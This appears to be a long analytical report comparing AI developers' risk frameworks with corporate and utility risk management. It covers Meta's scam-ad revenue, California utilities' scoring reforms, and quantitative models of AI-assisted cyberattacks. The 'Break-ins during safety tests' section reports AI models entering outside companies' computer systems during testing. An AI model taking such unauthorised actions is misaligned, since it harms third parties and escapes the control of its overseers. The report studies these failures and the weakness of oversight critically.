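The clearest documented case of a company comparing harm to the public with its own exposure comes from Meta's advertising business, not its AI models. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods.

According to a document from November 2024, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk. The document said this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement over them. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion. Reuters reported that, according to the same document, Meta's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation.

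According to other documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold more, which was meant to discourage scammers but also brought in money from those who paid. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million.

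Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a selective view that distorted the company's approach. He called the 10% estimate rough and too inclusive because it counted many legitimate advertisements, and said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. He also disputed that Meta acted only when regulators were about to act. He said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements in 2025. The documents included plans to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025.

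Even with these qualifications, the comparison with fines is what critics of enterprise risk management (ERM) fear. Scammers who pay $7 billion a year for advertisements presumably expect to take more than that from their victims, while Meta expected a penalty of at most $1 billion. In the terms of the earlier formula, Meta expected to bear only a small share of the harm, and it used that fact in an internal document to judge what the advertisements would cost the company.

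Stelling and colleagues found that Meta's safety framework lists widespread economic damage from fraud and scams among the outcomes Meta wants to prevent. The framework applies to what Meta's most advanced models make possible, so it didn't cover advertisements that criminals bought. A company can evidently commit to preventing harm to the public in one document while weighing that harm against fines in another. Outsiders know about the second document only because it leaked, and no comparable leak has shown how Meta or any other developer ranks the risks of its frontier models.

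### Break-ins during safety tests

In the summer of 2026, several AI models entered outside companies' computer systems during testing. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and that a mistake in another company's test environment had connected the models to the internet. Days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing, in which it had deliberately given a Claude model internet access.

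Anthropic did not notice the three incidents when they happened. It found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs after a similar incident at OpenAI involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks why anyone should trust Anthropic to notice a more dangerous failure when it overlooked these.

US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the danger. In a follow-up letter, he listed this among the questions that Anthropic had failed to answer fully (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). An unheeded warning would point to a lack of authority, as at Enron, whereas no warning would suggest that nobody had identified the risk. Anthropic later told investors that it had found no evidence of models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

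Anthropic's framework covered the incidents only loosely. It did not list cyberattacks as a priority threat, which Mowshowitz calls an odd omission. It did list misaligned behaviour, but only where it could contribute to a catastrophe, and Anthropic excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes from that category. A model that broke into a real company because it thought the company was part of an exercise would be hard to classify under the framework.

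OpenAI's framework tracks cybersecurity, but its thresholds are based on a model's ability to carry out attacks. The harm a model could do during a test also depends on whether staff have isolated the test environment. A company could correctly decide that a model had crossed the threshold and still accidentally connect it to the internet.

Of the four faults that corporate disasters revealed, the incidents best fit a missed risk. They don't look like a company putting its own losses first, because even a selfish developer would have wanted to check the connection. A model that breaks into someone else's systems exposes its developer to lawsuits, hostile questions from politicians and embarrassment just before a share sale.

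### Outside checks on Anthropic's estimates

Anthropic's August Risk Report raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It also revised a February judgement about the risk from known weapons. Filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months, across 133 million exchanges between Anthropic's models and contractors (Constantin, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). Anthropic did not know this when it made the February judgement, and an outside reviewer who read only that month's report could not have caught the error.

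METR had more access when it reviewed the August report's section on automated research. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling in the speed of AI progress as a warning threshold if automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of it. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that the acceleration was still below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just under two and included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

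In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and thought the public version, which said "less than 2", understated the acceleration. The public wording would also be true of a factor of 1.2, which would lead a reader to very different conclusions.

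Anthropic's next statements on the subject appeared in its share prospectus. In the original filing on 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

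Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, which counts in its favour because a company that wanted to avoid the label could have waited for more data. But the declaration was also less burdensome than it might have been. Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording critical development work, testing its models more thoroughly and improving security, and it has said that it can't commit alone to the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry.

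The public can't check the forecast. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. If Anthropic is right that faster progress is dangerous, the redactions protect the public, but the same redactions also protect Anthropic from its competitors.

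Anthropic does allow some criticism to be published. It had the right to veto METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but the reviewers state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, however, so they could test its reasoning better than its facts.

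### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Checks like these depend partly on what a developer's staff can tell outsiders. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

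The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

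Both accounts could be partly true. A company that lets outside evaluators see its systems needs rules about what staff may share, and staff can break them with good intentions. To judge between the accounts, outsiders would need to see the rules, the messages to METR and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by people in other jobs. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, other employees may now hesitate to tell evaluators something unwelcome, whereas Enron's specialists did get their objections to management.

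### Models held back

Some decisions are evidence against the charge that developers put their own losses first. The most informative are those in which a company gave up money to prevent harm that would have fallen mainly on other people. A company that withheld a model only to avoid the risk of its own ruin would be doing what enterprise risk management recommends.

In March 2024, OpenAI publicly demonstrated Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, but limited access to a small group of partners, citing the potential for misuse. Fraudsters who imitate a relative's voice cause scattered losses that the developer rarely bears. Other companies were already selling voice cloning, so OpenAI was leaving the market to them by limiting access. It may also have feared a scandal in an election year.

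Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and said the following year that it had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and gained a large lead with the public. Anthropic couldn't have known how much it would lose by waiting, but it did give up the chance to be first. In April 2026 it again limited a release, offering Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. That sacrifice is harder to measure, because the partners could become paying customers and the announcement brought Anthropic a lot of attention.

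Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was more clearly expensive. The company rejected a condition that the US government could use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic has since warned investors that it could lose customers over the dispute however the court case ends. Most of the people it was trying to protect were not its customers. The refusal may have helped Anthropic recruit and keep staff who shared its views, but the company is very unlikely to have expected a fight with the government to be good for business.

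Other cases are ambiguous even when the company discloses them. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had built a model, called Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that it planned to use only internally. On a test of how well models could stand in for its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic might consider Model 2 too dangerous to release, or might just have built it for internal tasks. Keeping it internal prevents customers from misusing it and gives Anthropic's researchers a tool that competitors don't have, but it also gives up the revenue from selling it. Outsiders can't tell which of these effects decided the matter without seeing the company's internal comparison of them.

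## How California replaced its utilities' risk scores

California's large energy utilities are regulated monopolies, so every few years each asks the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to approve how much it may collect from customers, including money for safety. In 2010 a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. The state then passed a law making gas safety a top priority, and the CPUC began asking utilities to explain how they ranked the risks behind their spending requests.

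In 2016 the CPUC told the utilities to stop counting shareholders' losses in those rankings, and it later replaced their scoring methods. This is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on enterprise risk management (ERM), because the companies' methods are public and a regulator changed them. It is still a weak experiment because all the utilities had to change and no similar group kept the old scores.

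### How the utilities scored risks

The order covered Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison (SCE), and two Sempra utilities, which shared a method. Haine, Kane and O'Donnell (2016) reviewed the utilities' methods for the CPUC in *Evaluation Report on the Risk Evaluation Models and Risk-based Decision Frameworks* and found that all were based on ERM. SCE had derived its method mainly from ISO 31000 and partly from an earlier COSO guide, while Sempra's closely followed ISO 31000. The utilities' methods are therefore much more clearly linked to corporate risk management than AI companies' safety frameworks are.

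Each utility rated the consequences of a possible event from 1 to 7 in several categories. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Interim Decision Adopting the Multi-Attribute Approach (or Utility Equivalent Features)* (2016) compares the weights the utilities used.

| Consequence | PG&E | Sempra | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 30% | 40%, including environment | Unweighted |
| Reliability | 25% | 20% | Unweighted |
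| Environment | 5% | Under safety | Unweighted |
| Compliance | 5% | 20% | Unweighted |
| Trust | 5% | None | None |
| Financial | 30% | 20% | Unweighted |

SCE added its five categories together, which gave them equal weight. All three methods counted shareholders' interests or the company's financial performance. For example, the financial category at San Diego Gas & Electric, one of the Sempra utilities, included fines, legal actions and "disallowance", which is when the CPUC refuses to let a utility charge customers for a cost.

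The utilities agreed on a common safety scale, on which "many" deaths scored 7 and "few" deaths scored 6. Industrial customers objected that one utility's "few" could be another's "many". The top score also had no upper limit on the number of deaths it covered.

### Ranking two events

A simplified example shows how the financial categories could change a ranking. The scores below are invented, but the weights are PG&E's.

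| Consequence | PG&E's weight | Deadly event | Costly event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 30% | 7 | 1 |
| Reliability | 25% | 2 | 5 |
| Environment | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Compliance | 5% | 3 | 4 |
| Trust | 5% | 4 | 5 |
| Financial | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| **Weighted total** | | **3.95** | **4.15** |

The costly event ranks first, although it hurts almost nobody and the other kills many people. If PG&E dropped the compliance, trust and financial weights and scaled up the rest to total 100%, the deadly event would score 4.5 and the costly one 2.67.

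PG&E's real formula was not linear. Haine and colleagues show that it was equivalent to

*f*^(1/4) × (*W*₁*C*₁ + … + *W*₆*C*₆)^(1/2),

where *f* is how often the event happens in a year, each *W* is a weight, and each *C* is 10 raised to the power of the 1-to-7 score. A 7 therefore counts ten times as much as a 6, and an event's highest score usually swamps the others. If the two events are equally frequent, the costly one still ranks first, but only by 0.5%. Without the three categories, the deadly event's score is about 11 times higher.

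PG&E gave safety and financial impact the same weight, so the worst financial loss on its scale counted as much as "many" deaths. The same was true at SCE. At Sempra, such a loss counted half as much as "many" deaths.

PG&E already used both rankings for different purposes. Its risk evaluation tool used all six categories to show executives the ten operational risks most likely to threaten the company. A separate budgeting tool ranked safety projects with the same formula, but Haine and colleagues found that it included only the safety, reliability and environment categories. Financial losses could influence which risks executives noticed but didn't directly affect a project's score. Anyone who saw only the first tool would have overestimated how much PG&E's own losses influenced its budget.

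The formula also gave extra weight to rare disasters. In an example from the staff report, one event happens ten times a year with a consequence of 100,000 units each time, and another happens once in a thousand years with a consequence of 300 million. The frequent event has more than three times the expected harm, but PG&E's formula gives it 562 points and the rare one 3,080. The staff accepted that society might have good reasons to worry more about disasters, but objected to building this preference into a score meant to compare risks objectively.

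This preference could correct one of the AI company's mistakes in the earlier example. If the company applied PG&E's formula to its own dollar losses, the $10 trillion catastrophe would move above the copyright suit, even though bankruptcy caps the company's loss. But the scams would still rank last. A strong aversion to disaster can partly make up for ignoring other people's losses when the harm comes from one event, but not when it is spread over millions of small thefts.

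### Taking shareholders out

The CPUC's staff recommended removing shareholders' financial interests from the models that utilities used to justify their spending requests. The staff argued that utilities should choose safety work to benefit customers, because customers paid for it. A fine, for example, might matter a great deal to shareholders but had no direct effect on safety.

The utilities replied that shareholders' and customers' interests were "intertwined" because, for example, a fall in a utility's credit rating could raise customers' bills. They also said that removing financial impacts would not materially change the ranking of the top safety risks. A coalition of utility employees' unions added that mid-level professionals did most of the planning and simply wanted to make the system safer.

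The Utility Consumers' Action Network, a customer group, answered that the utilities should not object to removing shareholders' interests if doing so would not change the ranking. The Mussey Grade Road Alliance, another participant in the case, pointed out that utility regulation exists because what is good for a utility is not always good for its customers.

The utilities may have ranked their safety risks correctly. If the deadliest accidents are also the most expensive, removing the expense from the scores will not change their order. The change matters more when a deadly event is ranked against one that is only expensive, as in the example above. The California Public Utilities Commission said it was "difficult to assess" how far shareholders' interests had affected the rankings. It told the utilities to remove those interests anyway, unless a utility could make a good case for an exception.

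### The 2018 scoring method

The replacement began as a proposal from customers, including industrial energy users and The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group. After tests and long negotiations, they reached a settlement with the utilities. The regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, approved it with changes in its *Phase Two Decision Adopting Safety Model Assessment Proceeding (S-MAP) Settlement Agreement* (2018).

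California required each utility to build a "multi-attribute value function", a formula that combines different kinds of harm into one score. The utility measures each kind of harm in ordinary units, such as deaths or dollars, and sets the range of possible outcomes. It converts each outcome to a score from 0 to 100, multiplies that by a weight, and adds the results. It then multiplies the total by the probability of the event to get the risk. For each safeguard, the utility divides the reduction in risk by the cost.

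The settlement also changed how risks reached the regulator. A utility first had to score every risk in its risk register on safety alone. It then calculated a full score for those in the top 40%, presented a preliminary list at a public workshop and explained its final choice. In the two-event example, the deadly event would score 7 at the first stage and the costly one 1, whatever weight the utility gave to money. But the safety screening covers only risks already in the register, which the utility still compiles.

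The method still excluded shareholders' financial interests, but it kept a financial category, which could cover losses to customers and others. The CPUC also required a weight of at least 40% for safety, unless a utility could justify a lower one. The parties to the settlement called such a minimum "purely cosmetic" because a weight's effect depends on the range of outcomes.

The CPUC's staff later published an example that shows the problem. Safety has a weight of 50% and a range of 0 to 100 deaths, so each death adds half a point. Financial losses have a weight of 25% and a range of up to $2 billion, so a $40 million loss also adds half a point. If the utility widened the safety range to 1,000 deaths, each death would add a twentieth of a point, the same as a $4 million loss. The safety weight would still be 50%, well above the minimum.

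Some utilities' filings implied too high a value per life, at about $100 million compared with the US Department of Transportation's official figure of $11.8 million for 2021. This made some safety projects look far more worthwhile than the official figure would have.

### The switch to dollars

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Phase II Decision Adopting Modifications to the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2022) replaced the weights with dollar values and abolished the 40% minimum. Utilities must normally use the Department of Transportation's dollar value for a death, though they can use another within a range published by the Department of Health and Human Services if they justify it. They value power cuts with a calculator from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory or justify an alternative.

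The staff's example shows how much the switch can change the balance between different harms. It uses a round $10 million per death.

| Consequence | Weighted score | Share of score | Dollar value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths | 10 | 35% | $0.2bn | 8% |
| 500 million customer-minutes without power | 6.25 | 22% | $1.25bn | 51% |
| $1 billion of financial losses | 12.5 | 43% | $1bn | 41% |

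The share of the total that comes from deaths falls from about a third to a twelfth. A method can therefore count harm to the public consistently and still give safety less weight than a company's old scores did. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether $10 million is a reasonable value for a life.

SCE objected that putting a specific value on life raised ethical issues. The CPUC replied that the old scores already put an implicit value on life. The official figure is an estimate of what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. Others can challenge the figure because it is stated.

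Dollar values also show whether a safeguard is worth its cost. A $50 million project expected to save one life is worth twice its cost if a life is valued at $100 million, but only about a quarter of its cost at $11.8 million. The weighted scores could show which of two projects reduced more risk per dollar, but not whether either was worth doing.

Some harms remained hard to include. The staff thought the official value of a life suited deaths from direct exposure to a wildfire but not injuries from its smoke, which can spread thinly over a large population. PG&E argued that it was not the right organisation to study the health effects of smoke. The CPUC told utilities to use public research in pilot studies of how smoke from the fires they cause affects disadvantaged communities. The electricity calculator also could not accurately value power cuts longer than 16 hours.

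The California Public Utilities Commission also put off deciding how much risk was acceptable. In 2016 the utilities said their spending proposals "imply" a risk tolerance, and the staff complained that this required everyone else to accept the proposals on blind faith. The commission was still postponing the question in 2022. By then it had changed whose losses the utilities counted and how they scored them, but it had not set a limit on the remaining risk.

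### What the reform changed

The reform clearly changed how utilities calculated risks, but it is less clear whether it changed how they ranked them. Sempra had already identified wildfires linked to its equipment as its top risk, and in 2013 San Diego Gas & Electric had launched a model for reducing wildfire risk. The old ERM scores evidently didn't prevent a utility from recognising its most serious danger to the public.

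Spending is even harder to trace to the scores. Utilities must rank safeguards by the ratio of benefits to costs, but they may depart from that ranking because of staffing, construction time, legal requirements or uncertainty in the models, as long as they explain why. Sempra's utilities said they had treated the earlier ratios as one piece of information, not the deciding factor, partly because of missing data and the CPUC's priorities.

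The timing also makes it hard to see an effect on wildfires. PG&E first used the 2018 method in a June 2020 filing on its rates for 2023. Sempra's utilities followed in 2021 and SCE in 2022. PG&E was the first to use the dollar values, in a 2024 filing on its rates for 2027. The CPUC revised the framework again in 2025, before every utility had used the 2022 version.

Even a large fall in wildfire deaths would be poor evidence that the new scores had saved lives, because much else changed in those years. In November 2018 a PG&E power line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people, and PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months later. The state required utilities to write wildfire plans, which a separate agency now oversees. PG&E began cutting off power to large areas in dangerous weather. Rain and wind also vary from year to year.

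The power cuts also complicate the outcome, because they can prevent fires but harm the people who lose power. In 2021 the CPUC told utilities to treat the cuts as a risk as well as a safeguard. A utility that counted only the fires it prevented could make almost any power cut look worthwhile.

### Caution with customers' money

TURN has objected that utilities spending customers' money have reason to be too cautious. Unlike an ordinary company, a California utility can usually recover the cost of its safeguards from customers. Its shareholders also earn a return on capital projects. Suppose a project would cost customers $1 billion and prevent $400 million of expected harm. It would be a net loss to society of $600 million, but shareholders could earn a return and face less risk of ruinous lawsuits.

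This objection applies especially to how utilities treat disasters. The CPUC let them keep using formulas that give large losses more than proportional weight, so a utility could value preventing one accident with 100 deaths more highly than preventing 100 accidents with one death each. Sempra's utilities wanted to keep this option. The extra weight may reflect public aversion to disasters, but it can also make an expensive project easier to justify.

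TURN represents people who pay utility bills, so it has its own reason to oppose spending, but high bills can also do harm. TURN and the Mussey Grade Road Alliance asked the CPUC to make utilities examine the health risks of unaffordable rates in their pilot studies. The CPUC encouraged the utilities to consider these risks but did not require it. Removing shareholders' losses from a ranking doesn't settle how to weigh the interests of the people a safeguard protects against those of the people who pay for it.

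### How AI companies differ

AI companies have no regulator that sets their prices and approves their safety budgets. The CPUC could demand the utilities' formulas because the utilities needed its permission to collect money. Customer groups could then hire experts, propose a rival method and question the results. AI companies publish their frameworks, but outsiders have no comparable chance to challenge a risk ranking before the company spends the money.

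Unlike the utilities, AI companies usually pay for safeguards themselves, so they have an incentive to spend less on them. Copying the utilities' cost-benefit ratios would not be enough if a company could raise its estimate of a safeguard's cost or lower its estimate of the risk without anyone checking.

The utilities had records of equipment failures, fires and power cuts, but still relied mostly on experts' estimates because some serious failures were very rare or had never happened. AI companies have even less accident data, although they could collect some on losses from AI-written scams.

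An AI company could exclude its own losses from a risk ranking even if it had no accident data. It could also use the official value of a life, though that figure is based on small risks to individuals and leaves out what else a society might lose if a million people died at once.

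## Ways of scoring risk by harm to society

California's regulator spent years negotiating a way to score utilities' risks by harm to the public. Other public bodies had already built such methods, mostly for industrial accidents and human rights, and researchers recently built one for AI. The methods differ in which harms they count, who does the scoring and what a company must do about a bad score.

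Three cases help compare these scoring methods. Two come from the earlier example: a catastrophe with a 0.1% yearly chance of killing a million people, and scams that take $500 each from ten million people. The third is a made-up case of harm to rights, in which an AI hiring tool rejects 20,000 qualified applicants a year because of their ethnicity.

### Limits on deaths

An FN curve shows how often accidents of different sizes are likely to happen. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis gives the yearly frequency, *F*, of accidents that kill at least that many people. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph, and a site fails if its curve rises above the line at any point. Koessler and colleagues note that when regulators limit deaths, they more often set several pairs of likelihood and severity, as this line does, than a single pair.

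*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is expected more often than once in 5,000 years. This limit is widely used, and analysts often extend it into a line on which accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. The table applies the line to an invented chemical plant, with all frequencies per million years.

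| Deaths | Accidents of this size | Accidents with at least this many deaths | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 570 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The plant passes at 10 and 100 deaths but fails at 1,000. Its expected harm is only three deaths a century, so a limit on expected harm alone might have allowed it.

The slope of the line is a value judgement that accident records can't settle, because it reflects how strongly a society dislikes large accidents. A Dutch guideline for hazardous sites requires accidents with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times rarer. At 100 deaths, it allows one accident in ten million years, while the extended British line allows one in 10,000 years.

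Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has separate risk limits for individuals and for society. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), an edition issued for consultation, treats a yearly risk of death as unacceptable above one in 1,000 for a worker and one in 10,000 for a member of the public. For accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, the limit is one in 100,000 a year. Inspectors don't press for further improvements if that risk is below one in ten million a year. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) gave the same two figures for these large accidents.

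As well as keeping risks below the limit, British employers must make them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a duty that applies at every level of risk. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains that a company may refuse a safeguard only if the money, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. ONR has no formula for "grossly", but it starts from evidence given to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, which suggested a factor of ten for high risks.

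In the earlier example, a $1 billion safeguard reduced expected societal harm by $5 billion. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would justify spending up to $5 billion on it, but with a factor of ten the company would have to buy it even if it cost $50 billion. Koessler and colleagues report complaints that ALARP is vague, causes harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation.

The operator of a nuclear plant estimates the risk and argues that it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge the argument. Most of the numerical limits have no legal force of their own, but ONR can refuse permission for an activity and will consider shutting down a plant that exceeds them. Similarly, under the UK Government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, an applicant for a spaceflight licence supplies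 the numbers and the regulator compares them with its own framework.

The US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is set per hour of use, so the number of failures it allows rises with use. If one type of aircraft flies ten million hours a year, the limit allows one such failure a century. A chatbot that held a billion conversations a day could meet a limit of one disaster per billion conversations and still cause a disaster every day. A limit for AI would therefore have to cover the total number of disasters per year.

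The extended British line allows an event that kills a million people no more than once in 100 million years. The catastrophe has a frequency of once in 1,000 years, which is 100,000 times too high. It is only 100 times too high under ONR's limit, because that limit puts 100 deaths and a million deaths in the same category, "100 or more". The open-ended top category of a risk matrix has the same fault. Both limits apply to single industrial sites, so they are at best a rough guide to an event of this size, but the catastrophe exceeds both by a wide margin.

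The scams and the hiring tool pass easily because they cause no deaths. A regulator could draw a similar curve for money lost to fraud, but it is much less clear what the axis would measure for discrimination.

### Scale, scope and irremediability

The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which its Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, cover harms that a count of deaths leaves out. Under them, companies should find out how their business could harm people's rights, consult the people affected, and deal first with the most severe harms. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (how hard it is to restore the victims to their earlier position).

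The principles address the critics' main charge by letting a company do this work within its enterprise risk management (ERM) only if it considers risks to the people whose rights it affects as well as risks to itself. According to the UN human rights office's guide to the principles, severity matters more than likelihood when a company decides which risks to tackle first.

This puts the catastrophe at the top, since it is extreme in all three respects and its low probability barely lowers its rank. The hiring tool also ranks high, because discrimination violates a recognised right and a rejected applicant may never recover lost years of their career. The scams have enormous scope, but $500 is a small loss for many victims and a refund would undo most of the harm. Under the UN guide, a harm can be severe in one respect alone, so a company could justify ranking the scams above or below the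 hiring tool.

Because severity gets so much weight, a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance could rank as high as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance, although reducing the likelier risk would save far more lives. The principles include no rule for weighing probability against harm, or the gravity of harm against the number of people affected.

Companies often score scale, scope and irremediability from 1 to 5 and add the scores. Suppose a company gives a fault that kills ten people 5 for scale, 1 for scope and 5 for irremediability, a total of 11, and gives widespread scams 2, 5 and 2, a total of 9. Adding the scores assumes that one point of scale, which measures how grave the harm is, is worth exactly as much as one point of scope, which measures how many people it affects. The company has probably never considered whether that is true. Adding also repeats the faulty arithmetic of risk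 matrices.

EU law turned these ideas into a reporting duty. Under "double materiality", a company must report on a sustainability issue if either the issue could significantly affect its finances or the company significantly affects people or the environment. In the earlier example, the copyright suit would matter mainly for the company's finances, while the scams would matter for their effect on people even if the company bore only 1% of the losses.

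The company makes both assessments itself, and an auditor gives limited assurance, a lighter check than the one for financial accounts. The law requires a company to describe a harm but not to reduce it. The original rules would have covered most companies with more than 250 employees, but under an EU deal reached in December 2025, only those with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover have to report. Those companies still have to apply double materiality.

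### Impact assessments for AI systems

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, adapts impact assessment to AI. Organisations use it to describe an AI system, its intended uses and foreseeable misuses, and its possible effects on individuals, groups and society. It starts with the people affected, as Guide 51 does, and covers harms to rights. But it is voluntary guidance and has no set scoring formula, and the organisation that builds or uses the system normally does the assessment.

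Since 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which scores risk by formula, before using many kinds of automated decision system. Officials answer a questionnaire about the project, the algorithm, the data and the effects on people's rights, health and economic interests. Each answer earns points, and the total as a percentage of the maximum determines which of four levels the system falls into. A separate set of questions covers safeguards, and a department that earns at least 80% of those points can deduct 15% from its risk score.

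Suppose a system that decides benefit claims scores 55% of the maximum (the numbers are invented). Level III begins just above 50%, so the system is at Level III, where a person must make the final decision on each claim. If the department earns 80% of the safeguard points, the score falls to 0.85 × 55%, or about 47%, and the system drops to Level II, where the software can decide alone. With 79% of the points, there would be no deduction and a person would still have to decide.

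As in a risk matrix, a small difference in points that crosses a boundary between levels therefore matters more than a large one within a level. The department answers the questions itself and may prefer the level that costs less to comply with. The points also reflect value judgements, such as how much an answer about health should count compared with one about privacy. But Canada publishes the questions, the points and the departments' results, so outsiders can challenge them.

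This assessment best suits systems like the hiring tool, which make decisions about identifiable people. It fits the catastrophe and the scams badly because it assesses a particular system that the government uses for a particular decision, and those harms result from what criminals do with a general-purpose model.

### Building a quantified risk model

Some researchers are trying to estimate the societal harm from AI directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Many of these researchers work at SaferAI, the nonprofit that graded the companies' frameworks.

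The researchers first chose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their categories allowed 560 combinations, and they kept nine that were realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI. In one, organised criminals break into small businesses, encrypt their files and demand a ransom.

Next they break the scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. To succeed, the criminals may have to get into the network, gain more privileges and move between machines, and the attack fails if any essential step fails. The chance of success is therefore the product of the chances for each step, given that the earlier steps worked.

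The researchers then use incident reports, case studies and an expert's review to estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. To check whether a reviewer was paying attention, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three.

Experts estimate the effect of AI using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They look at tasks of increasing difficulty and answer questions such as "If this is the hardest task an AI can solve, how likely are criminals using it to succeed at this step?" Each expert gives a best guess, a low value, a high value and a level of confidence. The experts then discuss their answers as a group and estimate again.

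The table shows how the pieces combine, with invented numbers.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attacks per group each year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected yearly damage | $50m | $144m |

The expected damage almost triples, although none of the factors doubles. Small increases also compound within the chain of events. If an attack has five steps, raising the chance of each from 55% to 60% raises the overall chance from about 5% to about 8%.

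Finally, a computer repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing values from one expert's range. This produces a spread of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure.

### What the cyber models found

In the models, the best AI systems of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs, who send deceptive messages to steal money or passwords. The estimated damage was considerably higher for an AI that could solve every task on the two benchmarks. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it made each attack more likely to work or more damaging.

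In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage fell. That could mean that AI tools sometimes hinder skilled attackers, but the fall was partly due to a flaw in the estimates. Human experts had estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, the attacks on small businesses. For the others, the researchers asked a language model to play five experts, and these simulated experts sometimes gave much narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average.

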